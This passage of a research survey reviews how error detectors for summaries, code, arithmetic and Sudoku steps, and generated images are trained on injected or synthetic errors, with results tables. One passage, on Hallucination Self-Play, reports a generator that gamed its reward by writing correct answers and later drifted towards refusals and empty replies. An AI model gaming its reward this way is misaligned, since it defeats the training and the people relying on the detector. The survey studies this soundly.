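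### Better labels or more realistic errors?

Unlike Falsesum, TrueTeacher uses real summaries, and its labels are more accurate. To separate the effects of these two differences, Gekhman and colleagues had the large language model relabel Falsesum's summaries. They also flipped some of TrueTeacher's labels until the labels were about as unreliable as Falsesum's. All four versions in the table include ANLI, and the scores are averages over the five original test sets.

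| Summaries | Labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Falsesum | Falsesum | 80.8 |
| Falsesum | Language model | 85.3 |
| Real | About as unreliable as Falsesum's | 85.5 |
| Real | Language model | 86.4 |

Either change alone brought most of the improvement. The gain from relabelling is surprising if unrealistic errors were Falsesum's main weakness, because relabelling doesn't change the text. But besides removing false negatives, relabelling turns altered summaries that are still correct into hard positives, so alteration no longer guarantees the label "false". Hard positives may also have helped in document search, where Thakur and colleagues found that relabelling false negatives as positives worked better than removing them.

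### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Developers of recent checkers still disagree about where to get errors. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that artificial negatives miss the errors that language models make, and that the mix of errors varies by subject. Its training data consist of summaries by four language models, with the unsupported passages marked. In *Face4RAG*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) found that six language models each made a different mix of errors when answering Chinese questions from supplied documents. Only 7 percent of the wrong answers contained faults of logic, such as reversing cause and effect, so they also wrote artificial examples of each type of error to test checkers on the rare ones.

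*PrefixNLI* (2025) trains on real errors from TrueTeacher's summaries, chosen for their realistic distribution, and on subtle errors that GPT-4 writes to cover types the real ones might lack. *FaithLens* (2025) has a reasoning model produce training examples with explanations, then filters them for quality. *TrueBrief* (2026) still swaps names in good summaries, then has a language model paraphrase them with small unsupported additions, but it does this to train a better summariser rather than a checker.

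Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, argue that a fixed generator's errors soon become too easy for the detector. They train the two in turn, starting with a detector trained on human-labelled errors. The detector judges each false answer ten times, and the generator's reward is the share of those judgements that are wrong, but an answer that the detector never catches gets no reward because it may be too hard to learn from.

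With this reward alone, the generator learned to write correct answers. When the detector accepted them, this counted as a mistake, and the answers entered its training data as false negatives. Yang and colleagues therefore gave a reward only if the answer left out the known solution or named something absent from the question and the documents. The generator then drifted towards refusals and empty replies, which they had to penalise separately. These rules make the labels more reliable but restrict the errors that the generator learns to make. An answer that includes the known solution and introduces no new names, but misstates how the facts are related, earns no reward. Yang and colleagues report that small detectors trained this way matched, and sometimes outperformed, much larger language models on two benchmarks.

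### Mistakes that people made

Newspaper corrections provide reliably labeled examples of natural errors. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (June 2026), Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara classified the errors in 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Some kinds were nearly absent from two collections of language-model errors they examined. These included names written with the wrong characters for the right sound, quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and wrong units, such as "per barrel" printed where "per gallon" was correct.

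Iwamoto and colleagues then wrote rules that insert seven of the common kinds of error into other Nikkei articles. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 six worked examples and asked it to find the errors without a source document, so it had to rely on the rest of the article and on what it had learned in training. The scores are F1, in percent. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are wrong with the share of wrong items that the model flags, and is low if either share is low.

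| Test | F1 per sentence | F1 per word |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial errors | 43.8 | 52.0 |
| 147 real corrections | 10.6 | 16.9 |

The drop shows that the artificial test is much easier than the real task it represents, even though its designers based it on real corrections. It does not show that training on corruptions fails, because nobody had trained GPT-5.4 on these artificial errors. The designers had also limited the real cases to errors that replacing words could fix, so the form of the errors cannot explain the gap. Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that the real errors require more background knowledge. Selection probably also contributes, because real corrections cover only errors that the writer and editors missed, whereas a rule also inserts mistakes that any editor would notice.

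Iwamoto and colleagues trained two smaller models on artificial errors. One improved from 10.9 to 36.2 percent per word and the other from 14.7 to 30.8 percent. Both tests also used artificial errors, so it remains unknown whether the training would help with real corrections.

*HalluPeer* (September 2026) runs that kind of test in another field, on errors in reviews of scientific papers. Its detectors were trained on errors that one language model had inserted into reviews. They did almost as well on errors inserted by two other models, so they had learned more than the patterns specific to the first model. On 1,161 real reviews containing 20 genuine errors, the best-documented detector found all 20, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1 percent.

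This is better transfer than Goyal and Durrett found, but 20 cases are few, and a detector that catches only 86 percent of such errors would still find all 20 about one time in twenty. The false alarms are a bigger practical problem. If each error is in a different review and the false alarm rate applies to whole reviews, the detector wrongly flags about 250 reviews, so only about 7 percent of its warnings are correct.

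## Finding bugs in code after training on injected bugs

Programmers have published huge amounts of working code, but records of individual bugs are scarce. Researchers who train bug detectors therefore often add bugs to working code, much as others create factual errors to train summary checkers. The positives are correct functions (named, self-contained pieces of a program), and the negatives are copies with injected bugs.

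### A variable in the wrong place

In a variable-misuse bug, the programmer uses one variable where another belongs. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, found one in imgaug, a library for altering images. A function there shifts a picture by x_px pixels horizontally and y_px pixels vertically, and first checks both distances. The vertical part of the check reads

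`y_px < 1e-4 or x_px > 1e-4`

where the second variable should be y_px again. The programmer probably copied the horizontal part and changed only one of the two names.

To inject such a bug, a program replaces one use of a variable in a function with another variable available at that point, choosing at random among all the possible substitutions. In a function that calculates library fines, it might change `days_late * daily_fine` to `days_late * title`. A programmer would notice this bug the first time the function produced a fine. Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, conjecture that developers catch most simple bugs while testing on their own machines. The bugs left in a project's history are the few that escaped this testing, so they are likely to be harder to notice than random ones.

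### Changing one thing at a time

He and colleagues trained a detector on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with one injected bug. They used CuBERT, a BERT-like model pre-trained on program code. They measured precision, the share of the detector's warnings that were about buggy functions, and recall, the share of buggy functions it flagged. To find real bugs, they searched the history of public Python projects for fixes to bugs of the same kinds as the injected ones. They then built three test sets, each differing from the previous one in a single respect.

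| Buggy functions | Correct functions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 336 with injected bugs | 336 | Close to perfect |
| 336 with real bugs | 336 | Recall 56 points lower, precision 7 points lower |
| 336 with real bugs | 61,539 | Precision about 3 percent |

The first two sets contain the same correct functions, so replacing the bugs could not change the number of false alarms. Precision fell between them only because the detector found fewer bugs.

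The paper gives exact figures on the third set for a very similar detector, also trained only on injected bugs. It had 35.4 percent recall and 3.43 percent precision, so it flagged 119 of the 336 buggy functions. If those 119 were 3.43 percent of its warnings, it issued about 3,470 warnings and falsely flagged about 3,350 of the 61,539 correct functions, or 5.4 percent.

On a balanced test with 336 correct functions, the same rate would produce only 18 false alarms, and precision would be 119/(119 + 18), or 87 percent. Precision is lower on the third test set only because it has 183 correct functions for every buggy one. He and colleagues cite an estimate that the ratio in real code is about 2,000 to one, which would lower precision to 0.3 percent.

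The same arithmetic separates the two causes of failure. Suppose the injected bugs had perfectly imitated real ones, so that the detector found 91.4 percent of the real bugs instead of 56 points fewer. With the same false-alarm rate, its precision on the balanced test would be 94 percent, about 8 points higher than before, which is close to the measured difference of 7. On the third test set, its precision would still be only 8 percent, and even a detector that found every bug would reach just 9 percent at this false-alarm rate. The corruption process therefore accounts for the loss of recall, but nearly all of the loss of precision comes from the rarity of bugs.

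In principle, rarity is the easier of the two problems to correct. Going from equal numbers of correct and buggy functions to 183 correct functions for each buggy one only adds log 183, or 5.2, to every function's ideal score for being correct. A developer can allow for this by setting a stricter threshold for warnings. But that helps only if the detector ranks real bugs as more suspicious than correct code, which depends on the bugs it trained on.

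### Injected bugs first, real bugs second

He and colleagues trained their own detector in two stages. The first used 147,409 correct functions and the same number with injected bugs. The second used 118,888 correct functions and only 626 real bugs. The table compares this method with four other ways of using the data to detect variable misuse. The last two columns are calculated from the reported percentages.

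| Training | Precision | Recall | Real bugs found, of 336 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs only | 3.4 | 35.4 | 119 | About 3,350 |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both sets mixed in one stage | 5.7 | 24.1 | 81 | About 1,350 |
| Injected bugs twice, rare the second time | 35.6 | 6.3 | 21 | 38 |
| Injected bugs, then real ones | 64.8 | 13.7 | 46 | 25 |

Training twice on injected bugs cut the false alarms from about 3,350 to 38, because the second stage had the natural share of correct code. Most of the gain in precision therefore came from teaching the detector that bugs are rare. Using real bugs in the second stage more than doubled the number of bugs found and also reduced the false alarms. Changing the threshold could not have done both. The drawback of the whole procedure is that the final detector misses 86 percent of the bugs.

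When trained on real bugs alone, the detector learned never to issue a warning, which is the right answer for about 99.5 percent of that training set. The injected set contains 235 times as many bugs, and they make up half of its examples, so a detector that never issues a warning would be wrong half the time. He and colleagues suggest that the first stage, on injected bugs, teaches the model which features matter for finding bugs, and that the second adapts those features to real ones. In support of this, they found that the detector began to flag functions only once the first stage contained enough injected examples.

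Mixing the two sets achieved neither aim. Real bugs made up only 0.4 percent of the bugs in the mixture, and more than a third of its functions were buggy.

The benefit of the first stage varied with the type of bug. For wrong operators, such as "equals" where the programmer needed "is contained in", training on real bugs alone gave 47.7 percent precision and 25.9 percent recall. Adding the first stage raised precision to 52.3 percent and recall to 44.0 percent.

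He and colleagues also compared rankings by average precision, which combines the results at all thresholds instead of fixing one. Two-stage training scored three to four times as high as training on injected bugs alone for variable misuse and wrong operators, so it improved the ranking itself. It had no clear advantage for function arguments in the wrong order, where the second stage may have done little more than make the detector flag less code. *Can we learn from developer mistakes?* (2022) also reports that training on a small set of real fixes after a large set of injected bugs improved the detection and repair of real bugs.

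### Checking the warnings by hand

He and colleagues ran the finished detectors on other public projects and read 100 randomly chosen warnings of each type. They counted a warning as a quality issue if the code worked but was poorly written, for instance because it contained an unused variable.

| Type of warning | Bugs | Quality issues | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse | 50 | 10 | 40 |
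| Wrong operator | 6 | 80 | 14 |
| Wrong operator, style warnings filtered out | 37 | 11 | 52 |
| Swapped arguments | 17 | 3 | 80 |

For variable misuse, this roughly matches the precision on the test set. Developers had merged seven of the 24 corrections that He and colleagues submitted within two days, including one for the widely used NumPy library. For swapped arguments, however, the precision was 20 percent even with quality issues included, compared with 73.7 percent on the test set. The test-set figure was based on only 19 warnings.

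The 80 quality issues show that a detector can also learn an unintended concept from real bugs. Most of them involved comparisons that work but break a Python convention. The training set included corrections of such comparisons as bug fixes, so the detector learned to flag the comparisons.

### BugLab's learned injector

Allamanis and colleagues had earlier tried to improve the injected bugs themselves. Their system, BugLab, trains two models together. A selector chooses which bug to insert into a function and where, and a detector tries to locate and repair it. The selector can misuse a variable, swap arguments, or replace an operator or a constant. It learns to choose bugs that the detector often fails to locate or repair, so it supplies hard negatives.

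The table gives the percentage of bugs that the detector both located and repaired correctly. The last column gives the percentage of corrected versions of real bugs that it classified as correct.

| Choice of training bugs | New random bugs | 2,374 real bugs | Corrected functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.4 | 21.2 | 47.5 |
| Learned selector | 69.6 | 24.2 | 32.9 |
| Learned selector and harmless rewrites | 70.3 | 26.4 | 32.6 |

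The selector improved results on real bugs by 3 points but made almost no difference on random ones, so a developer who tested only on random bugs would have thought it useless. Harmless rewrites, such as renaming a variable throughout a function, work as hard positives when the selector makes no other change to the function. The detector became worse at recognising correct code, but the area under its precision-recall curve rose from 0.108 to 0.160 with the selector alone, so it was doing more than issuing extra warnings.

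Hard negatives need not be realistic. Swapped arguments made up 24 percent of the bugs the selector chose but 12 percent of the real bugs, while wrong comparisons made up 7 percent of the selector's bugs and 17 percent of the real ones. The selector also produced false negatives, which are changes labeled as bugs that leave the code correct. For example, Python's `find` returns −1 when it finds nothing and never returns a lower number, so changing `== -1` to `<= -1` when checking its result has no effect. BugLab counted such changes as bugs, and its detector then suggested the reverse edits in other people's code. Of 1,000 warnings about popular Python packages, Allamanis and colleagues confirmed only 19 as real bugs.

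When He and colleagues trained a detector of the same design on BugLab's bugs, its recall on their realistic test set was 50.6 percent, compared with 36.3 percent when trained on random bugs. Precision was about 1 percent in both cases. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of 24 percent with BugLab's bugs and 15 percent with random bugs, so the higher recall may come partly from flagging more code overall.

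*DeepMutants* (2021) fits injected bugs to their context to make them more realistic, and reports a gain of 5.82 percent on real bugs. It also reports that detectors do best on the kind of injected bug they were trained on.

### OpenAI's critic and bugs inserted by people

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and used it to train CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that people would rate highly.

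In this training, raters judge each critique against the inserted bug, which is a known error, whereas in He and colleagues' first stage the inserted bug supplies the label. A critique has to explain what is wrong, so CriticGPT would not earn a good rating just by noticing that someone had edited the code. McAleese and colleagues also looked for obvious artefacts by training classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers struggled, but larger ones did better.

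Raters compared critiques from CriticGPT and human reviewers on two sets of code. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques more than 80 percent of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63 percent of the time on code with natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier rater had caught.

Part of this difference comes from the human reviewers. People had already found all the natural bugs, and reviewers wrote comprehensive critiques of that code more often than of code with inserted bugs. The model's lead over them would therefore have been smaller on natural bugs even if it were equally good on both kinds. But training had also narrowed what the critic looked for. McAleese and colleagues report that, before they added a search step, the model learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, and could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on natural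 bugs. The search step restored much of the thoroughness by generating 28 candidate critiques and favouring longer ones among those the reward model scored highly.

Training on inserted bugs still helped critics find natural ones. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, according to automatic ratings by GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because human raters agreed less often about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to.

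The 63 percent can't be compared directly with He and colleagues' results, because it measures preference and all the code in that test had a known bug, so the rarity of bugs played no part. In an experiment closer to ordinary use, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who saw the critique agreed 24 percent of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters judged 6 percent of the answers first rated flawless that harshly. The critic found many overlooked problems, but most of its reports did not lead to a much lower rating.

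By late 2025, OpenAI was using a later model to review all its internal code changes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that over 80 percent of developers' reactions were positive, and that real use revealed difficulties fixed benchmarks had missed.

### Synthetic bugs for today's language models

Researchers often use synthetic bugs to train recent language models to repair whole projects. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared bugs that a model inserts on purpose with bugs it causes by accident. To get accidental bugs, they asked Claude Sonnet 4 to add a feature to a project and kept the result whenever existing tests failed. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to fix the bugs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from GitHub projects. Training on accidental bugs gave results 2 percent better than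 training on deliberate ones, with about half as many examples.

The accidental bugs also resembled real ones more closely in type, but the changes that introduced them were larger, touching 4.2 files on average compared with 1.2 for the real bugs. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) tries to make bugs realistic in another way, by training a model on real fixes in reverse so that it turns working code back into the buggy version.

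People now find it hard to tell synthetic bugs from real ones. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), experienced Python programmers correctly labelled only 55 percent of bugs as real or synthetic. But bugs that look real to people may still contain traces that a model could use, as results from OpenAI's larger classifiers suggest.

Language models miss far fewer bugs than the detectors of 2022, though a gap between artificial and other bugs remains. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models on reviewing code for computer chips. They missed 9 of 504 bugs that a program had injected by making a single small change, and 28 of 504 bugs that language models had introduced while writing the same designs. Their main failing was rejecting correct code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested reviewers on bugs that people had confirmed in real software changes. The best reviewer, based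 on Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6 percent of the bugs that humans had found before accepting the change and 64.2 percent of those found only afterwards. It had five comments in which to mention the bug.

In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) show how training on synthetic bugs can make false alarms more common. They trained three models on programs that each had a one-line bug, and rewarded the models when the repaired program passed its tests. They then asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct. The table gives the percentage that each model left unchanged.

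| Model size | Before training | Reward for passing tests | Reward also for precise edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 30.6 | 19.3 | 48.0 |
| 9 billion | 36.6 | 30.7 | 51.6 |
| 27 billion | 31.1 | 26.9 | 45.8 |

Every program in training had a bug, so the models were never wrong to assume that one existed. The second reward, which counts how many of the edited lines the repair needed, made the models more restrained on correct programs, although they still saw none in training. Asking a model to fix a correct program is a severe test of restraint, because the request implies that the program has a bug. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, left only 48 percent of the correct programs alone. Zhan and colleagues report that their models' restraint carried over to the real problems in SWE-bench Verified, where the models solved more problems and did less damage to projects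 that somebody had already fixed.

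## Correcting arithmetic and Sudoku steps after training on injected mistakes

Artificial errors in summaries and code often differ in kind from those that summarisers and programmers make. One remedy is to make the artificial errors more realistic. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tests this remedy more strictly than the earlier cases did. The researchers modelled their injected mistakes on those small language models make in multiplication, and measured a close match between the two. The trained models still missed many natural errors.

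The aim was to teach a model to correct itself while it solves a problem. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and is rewarded for solving them, but this takes a lot of computation. Injecting errors takes less, and it had worked in robotics. A self-driving system trained only on correct driving drifted until it straddled the edge of its lane. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the system to steer back.

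### A wrong step and its correction

To multiply 1234 by 5678, the models write out seven steps: four multiplications by a single digit, then three additions. The first addition is 9872 + 86380 = 96252. To inject an error, a program replaces that step with three lines:

1. Add 9872 + 86380 to get 106252.
2. Ah! I made a mistake.
3. Add 9872 + 86380 to get 96252.

The solution then continues as before. The training loss covers the second and third lines but not the first, so the model reads the wrong step without learning to produce it.

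The error in 106252 imitates a carrying mistake. In the ten-thousands column, 8 plus the carried 1 makes 9, but the program treats it as 10. Half of the errors injected into additions are of this kind. The other half, and all the errors injected into the single-digit multiplications, change one or two digits or add a random number between −100 and 100. Wu and colleagues chose these error types after reading the mistakes of two models. They then tuned how often each type occurs to maximize the accuracy of one of those models, which they left out of the main experiment.

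The second task was Sudoku on a four-by-four grid. Every correct move filled a cell where only one number was possible. Half of the injected errors were invalid moves, and the other half filled a cell that still had more than one candidate.

Wu and colleagues used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-Math, gemma-3 and Llama-3.2. For each task, they trained one version of each model only on correct solutions and another on a mixture in which 80 percent of solutions were correct and 20 percent had one to four errors injected at random steps.

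### How closely the injected errors matched

To check how well injected errors match natural ones in multiplication, Wu and colleagues collected 100 solutions in which the version trained on correct solutions had made a calculation error. At the step where each error occurred, they drew 10,000 samples from the error injector. The samples included the exact natural error in 95.3 percent of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0 percent for gemma-3 and 96.0 percent for Llama-3.2.

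Coverage alone is a weak test, because even an error with a probability of 1 in 3,000 would turn up in 10,000 samples about 96 percent of the time. It is more convincing that, for 70 percent of Qwen2.5's errors and 30 percent of gemma-3's, the injector had a more than 15 percent chance of producing the exact wrong result. Only the carrying rule can make a single number that likely, so most of Qwen2.5's errors must have been carrying mistakes of the kind the injector makes.

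Wu and colleagues infer that the models' own characteristic errors often appeared in training. This is true of the types of error but not of the exact errors. For their check, they drew 10,000 errors at one step of one problem, but there are 81 million possible four-digit problems, and training rarely repeats one. They report no such check for Sudoku.

### Recognising and correcting natural errors

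In the main test, Wu and colleagues cut off a solution right after its first error and had the model trained on injected errors continue it. They counted the error as recognised if the model's next line was "Ah! I made a mistake", and as corrected if the line after that was right. The natural errors came from the version of the same model trained on correct solutions. The table gives the percentage of errors recognised.

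| Model and task | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100 | 78 |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94 | 8 |

Even in the first row, where recognition held up best, the share of errors corrected fell from 99 to 40 percent. Changing the randomness of the model's output or giving the correction more weight in training made little difference. The paper does not report how often the models flagged a correct step, so some of the recognition may come from a tendency to output the sentence whether or not the step is wrong.

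Training on injected errors raised accuracy on whole multiplication problems by less than five points. Qwen2.5 had little room to improve, because the version trained on correct solutions already solved 92 percent of the problems. Correcting 40 percent of its failures would add only about three points. On Sudoku, accuracy rose by roughly ten points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 but did not rise for gemma-3. Correction can't explain all of Qwen2.5's Sudoku gain, because recognising 8 percent of errors could add at most eight points, even if the model had previously failed every puzzle. The training probably also led it to make fewer mistakes in the first place.

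### What matching frequencies leaves out

With unlimited data, an ideal model trained on the injected multiplication errors would catch nearly all natural ones. Each step has one right result, which the injector never produces, so any wrong result it can produce has a density ratio of zero and the ideal model always flags it. The injector covers nearly all natural errors. Of the three reasons a classifier can miss the intended concept, the most likely here is that several rules fit the training examples and the model learned the wrong one.

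One such rule is to compare each step with the result the model itself would have given. Suppose a model always gets 95 percent of steps right and always gives the same wrong result on the other 5 percent. If a program injects errors at random steps, at least 95 percent of them fall on steps the model can do, and the comparison exposes them. The model's natural errors all fall on the other steps, where the written result agrees with its own, so it catches none of them. The two sets of errors could still contain the same types of mistake in the same proportions. (The rule would also flag correct results on the difficult steps, but these are rare enough to keep the training loss low.)

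Matching the overall frequencies therefore doesn't ensure that each error occurs in the right context. The coverage check partly accounts for context, since it samples errors at the step where the model failed. But in training the injector chose steps at random, while natural errors are concentrated where the model is weak. The model also already gives natural errors a high probability, so they don't stand out the way injected ones usually do.

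Wu and colleagues also tried prompting language models to write more realistic errors. The results were often implausible, or they included text saying that the model was making a mistake, which is an obvious artefact.

### Which explanations the experiments test

One of two explanations Wu and colleagues considered was that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it, so a model that can't do the step can't check it either. They added Sudoku to test this, because checking whether a move breaks the rules is much easier than finding the next move. But Qwen2.5 recognised only 8 percent of natural Sudoku errors, so the difficulty of checking doesn't fully explain the failures. The test is imperfect because Sudoku also differs from multiplication in many other ways.

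They favor the explanation that the injected errors don't match the errors a model makes in context. The drop in recognition fits this explanation, but the experiments don't isolate the mismatch as the cause. Natural errors occur at steps where a nearly identical model has just failed, so the right answer is also harder to find there. The model would probably correct fewer errors at those steps however the training errors were chosen. A cleaner comparison would insert the same type of error at steps the model can do and at steps it can't.

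The most direct test would be to train on the model's own errors. Wu and colleagues decided against this because it is close to reinforcement learning, which they wanted to avoid, and because it needs an accurate way to check each step. Yet their grading program could find the first wrong step in both tasks. They also didn't run reinforcement learning on either task, so it remains a conjecture that reinforcement learning works because it uses the model's own errors.

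The "natural" errors came from a related model, and a model's own errors may be even harder for it to correct. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes an earlier finding by Kumar and colleagues that models trained on worked corrections could fix the base model's errors but not their own.

These results come from very small models and two tasks with short, rigid solutions. A larger model might learn a more general way of checking, and its advantage in checking over solving might be greater on harder puzzles. Wu and colleagues lacked the computing power to train the stronger models such puzzles would require.

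### Admitting a mistake and then repeating it

On multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognised 78 of every 100 natural errors and corrected 40. In the other 38 cases, it output that it had made a mistake but still gave a wrong result. Comparing the step with its own answer can't explain these cases, particularly those in which it repeated the original result. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to compute a step and to check it as separate processes, without learning to use the check to change the computation.

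The paper is unclear about how often Qwen2.5 repeated its original step exactly. It gives a figure of 25 percent of the cases in which the model failed to correct an error, or 15 of every 100 errors. Elsewhere it says that models almost always repeated the original step when they recognised an error without correcting it, which would be nearly 38 of every 100.

A larger model also learned to admit errors more often without getting better at fixing them. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B on machine-written answers that begin off topic, acknowledge the error and start again. As in the multiplication experiment, the loss excluded the faulty part. The researchers then pushed the model off topic by altering its internal activations. The more false starts its training data contained, the more often it tried again, but its attempts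 at correction were no more successful.

### Two reports of better transfer

Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) seem to have had more success in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*. They trained two classifiers to label each step of an argument true or false. The arguments were logic puzzles about invented categories ("Every yumpus is an impus"), and a program had negated each step with probability one half. On puzzles longer than those in training, the larger classifier labelled about 96 percent of steps correctly, compared with 67 percent for the same language model given only instructions and examples.

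However, that test used the same random negations as the training data. Some negated steps in the paper's examples also begin with a stray "not", as in "not Shumpuses are sterpuses", so the classifier could have recognised them by their form.

In the paper's test on natural errors, 92 percent of labels on logic puzzles and 86 percent on common-sense questions agreed with GPT-4.1's. But those labels came from a search method, not from the trained classifier. The search is given the right final answer and looks for the true-or-false labels to which the language model assigns the highest probability together with that answer. To correct natural errors without knowing the answer, Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier on 10,000 arguments that a language model had written. This raised the share of right answers from 71.2 to 73.0 percent on the puzzles and from 74.1 to 75.6 percent on the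 common-sense questions. None of these experiments trained a classifier on injected errors and tested it on natural ones, and Kim and colleagues describe their evidence on natural errors as preliminary.

In *Q-NL Verifier*, Schwabe, Siebel and colleagues (2025) did test that kind of transfer. Their verifier judges whether an English question has the same meaning as a database query. The positives were translations by GPT-4o, and a language model wrote the negatives by keeping the wording similar but changing the meaning. They tested the verifier on translations that four language models and paid online workers wrote for 300 queries, and judged by hand which translations were correct. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported percentages.

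| Translator | Correct translations (%) | Verifier's accuracy (%) | Wrong translations caught | Correct translations rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 61 | 82 | About 103 of 117 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88 | 91 | About 20 of 36 | 3 |
| o1-mini | 94 | 92 | About 10 of 18 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 93 | About 3 of 9 | 5 |
| People | 60 | 66 | About 94 of 120 | 42 |

The verifier's 93 percent accuracy on GPT-4o's translations is lower than the 97 percent it would score by accepting everything. The best evidence of transfer comes from Llama 3's translations, where the verifier caught most of the errors and rejected relatively few correct translations. Llama 3 often made the fairly conspicuous mistake of adding statements that were not in the query. GPT-4o's rare errors were subtler, such as reversing which of two bodies of water flows into the other, and the verifier probably missed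 most of them.

It also rejected 42 percent of the correct translations by people, whose phrasing differs from GPT-4o's. A second version, which compares separate embeddings of query and question, was somewhat more accurate on the human translations, at 72 percent. Schwabe and colleagues give no score on new artificial negatives, so we can't tell how much accuracy either version lost when tested on natural errors instead.

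### Training on a model's own errors

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, trained a verifier on a language model's own errors. They first trained a small model to write strings of balanced brackets, such as "[()]". They gave it unusual beginnings to complete and collected 441 incorrect strings, each cut off at the first wrong bracket. As positives, they used 441 correct strings with the same distribution of lengths, so the verifier could not tell the two sets apart by length.

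The verifier was a single linear layer that took the language model's internal representation of a string as input. On 90 strings held out from training, it averaged 93 percent accuracy over ten repetitions. When the verifier rejected a string during generation, the program deleted the last four brackets and replaced them with the model's most probable choices, up to four times per string. On 10,000 new string beginnings, this reduced faulty strings from 240 to 179 when the model avoided improbable brackets, and from 462 to 200 when it didn't.

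The experiment also suggests why models repeat their mistakes. When the model restarted just before a known error, it completed only 33 percent of strings correctly. This rose to 37 percent when Botta and colleagues first deleted one more bracket, and to 79 percent when they deleted eight. In the multiplication experiment, the model had to retry the same step with the wrong result still in its context.

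Botta and colleagues repeated the method with CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the task of writing test cases for a simple Python function. The verifier reached 96 percent accuracy on held-out examples. With it, 71.4 percent of the requested test cases were correct and distinct, compared with 66.3 percent with a verifier that gave random scores and 66.0 percent with no verifier, but the standard errors are large enough that the gain may be noise. Their results show that a model's own errors can be useful, but they can't show whether those errors are more useful than injected ones, because no verifier was trained on injected errors in either task.

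Several groups adopted the same idea in 2026 for diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens over several passes and may need to revise earlier choices. *DMax* (2026) argues that random wrong tokens make the text so unnatural that the model spends much of its capacity on restoring plausible language, and replaces them with tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) includes errors that the model made with high confidence, because it is most likely to keep those. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) also trains a model to correct its own wrong tokens. *BackPlay* (2026) keeps the generator fixed and trains a small added network to detect its errors, so the network learns from errors made by the same generator it will check in use.

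However, a model's own errors may not be enough to teach it to correct itself. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports a pilot with two Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol marked where their solutions had gone wrong, and a teacher model that could see the right solution wrote corrections. Training on the corrections that passed a check made similar corrections more probable, but it did not reliably help the models recover from errors and sometimes lowered their accuracy. The pilot could have missed a modest benefit, because it tested only 20 to 25 questions per model and the models already answered 86 to 92 percent of them correctly before this training.

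## Telling generated images from photographs

A detector of generated images is meant to learn where an image came from, so the faint traces that a generator leaves in the pixels are legitimate evidence, whereas a document retriever that learns to recognise machine-written text has taken a shortcut. Researchers usually take the photographs, which are the positives, from existing collections and produce the negatives with a generator, so the two sets can also differ in file format, size and subject. A detector can learn any of these differences, and its accuracy on new images from the same two sources doesn't show which ones it has learned.

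### Training on one generator and testing on others

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a standard network to tell 360,000 photographs from 360,000 images made by a single generator, ProGAN. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns by trying to fool a classifier. They tested the detector on images from eleven generators, including ProGAN.

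In some versions, they blurred a random half of the training images and compressed a random half as JPEG files, treating photographs and generated images alike. The table gives the detector's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks the images, as a percentage where chance is 50.

| Test images | Trained without blur or compression | Trained with both |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 72.2 | 88.2 |
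| CycleGAN | 84.0 | 96.8 |
| GauGAN | 67.0 | 98.1 |
| SAN (sharpened photographs) | 93.6 | 63.9 |
| DeepFake (swapped faces) | 98.2 | 66.3 |
| Average of all eleven | 90.1 | 90.8 |

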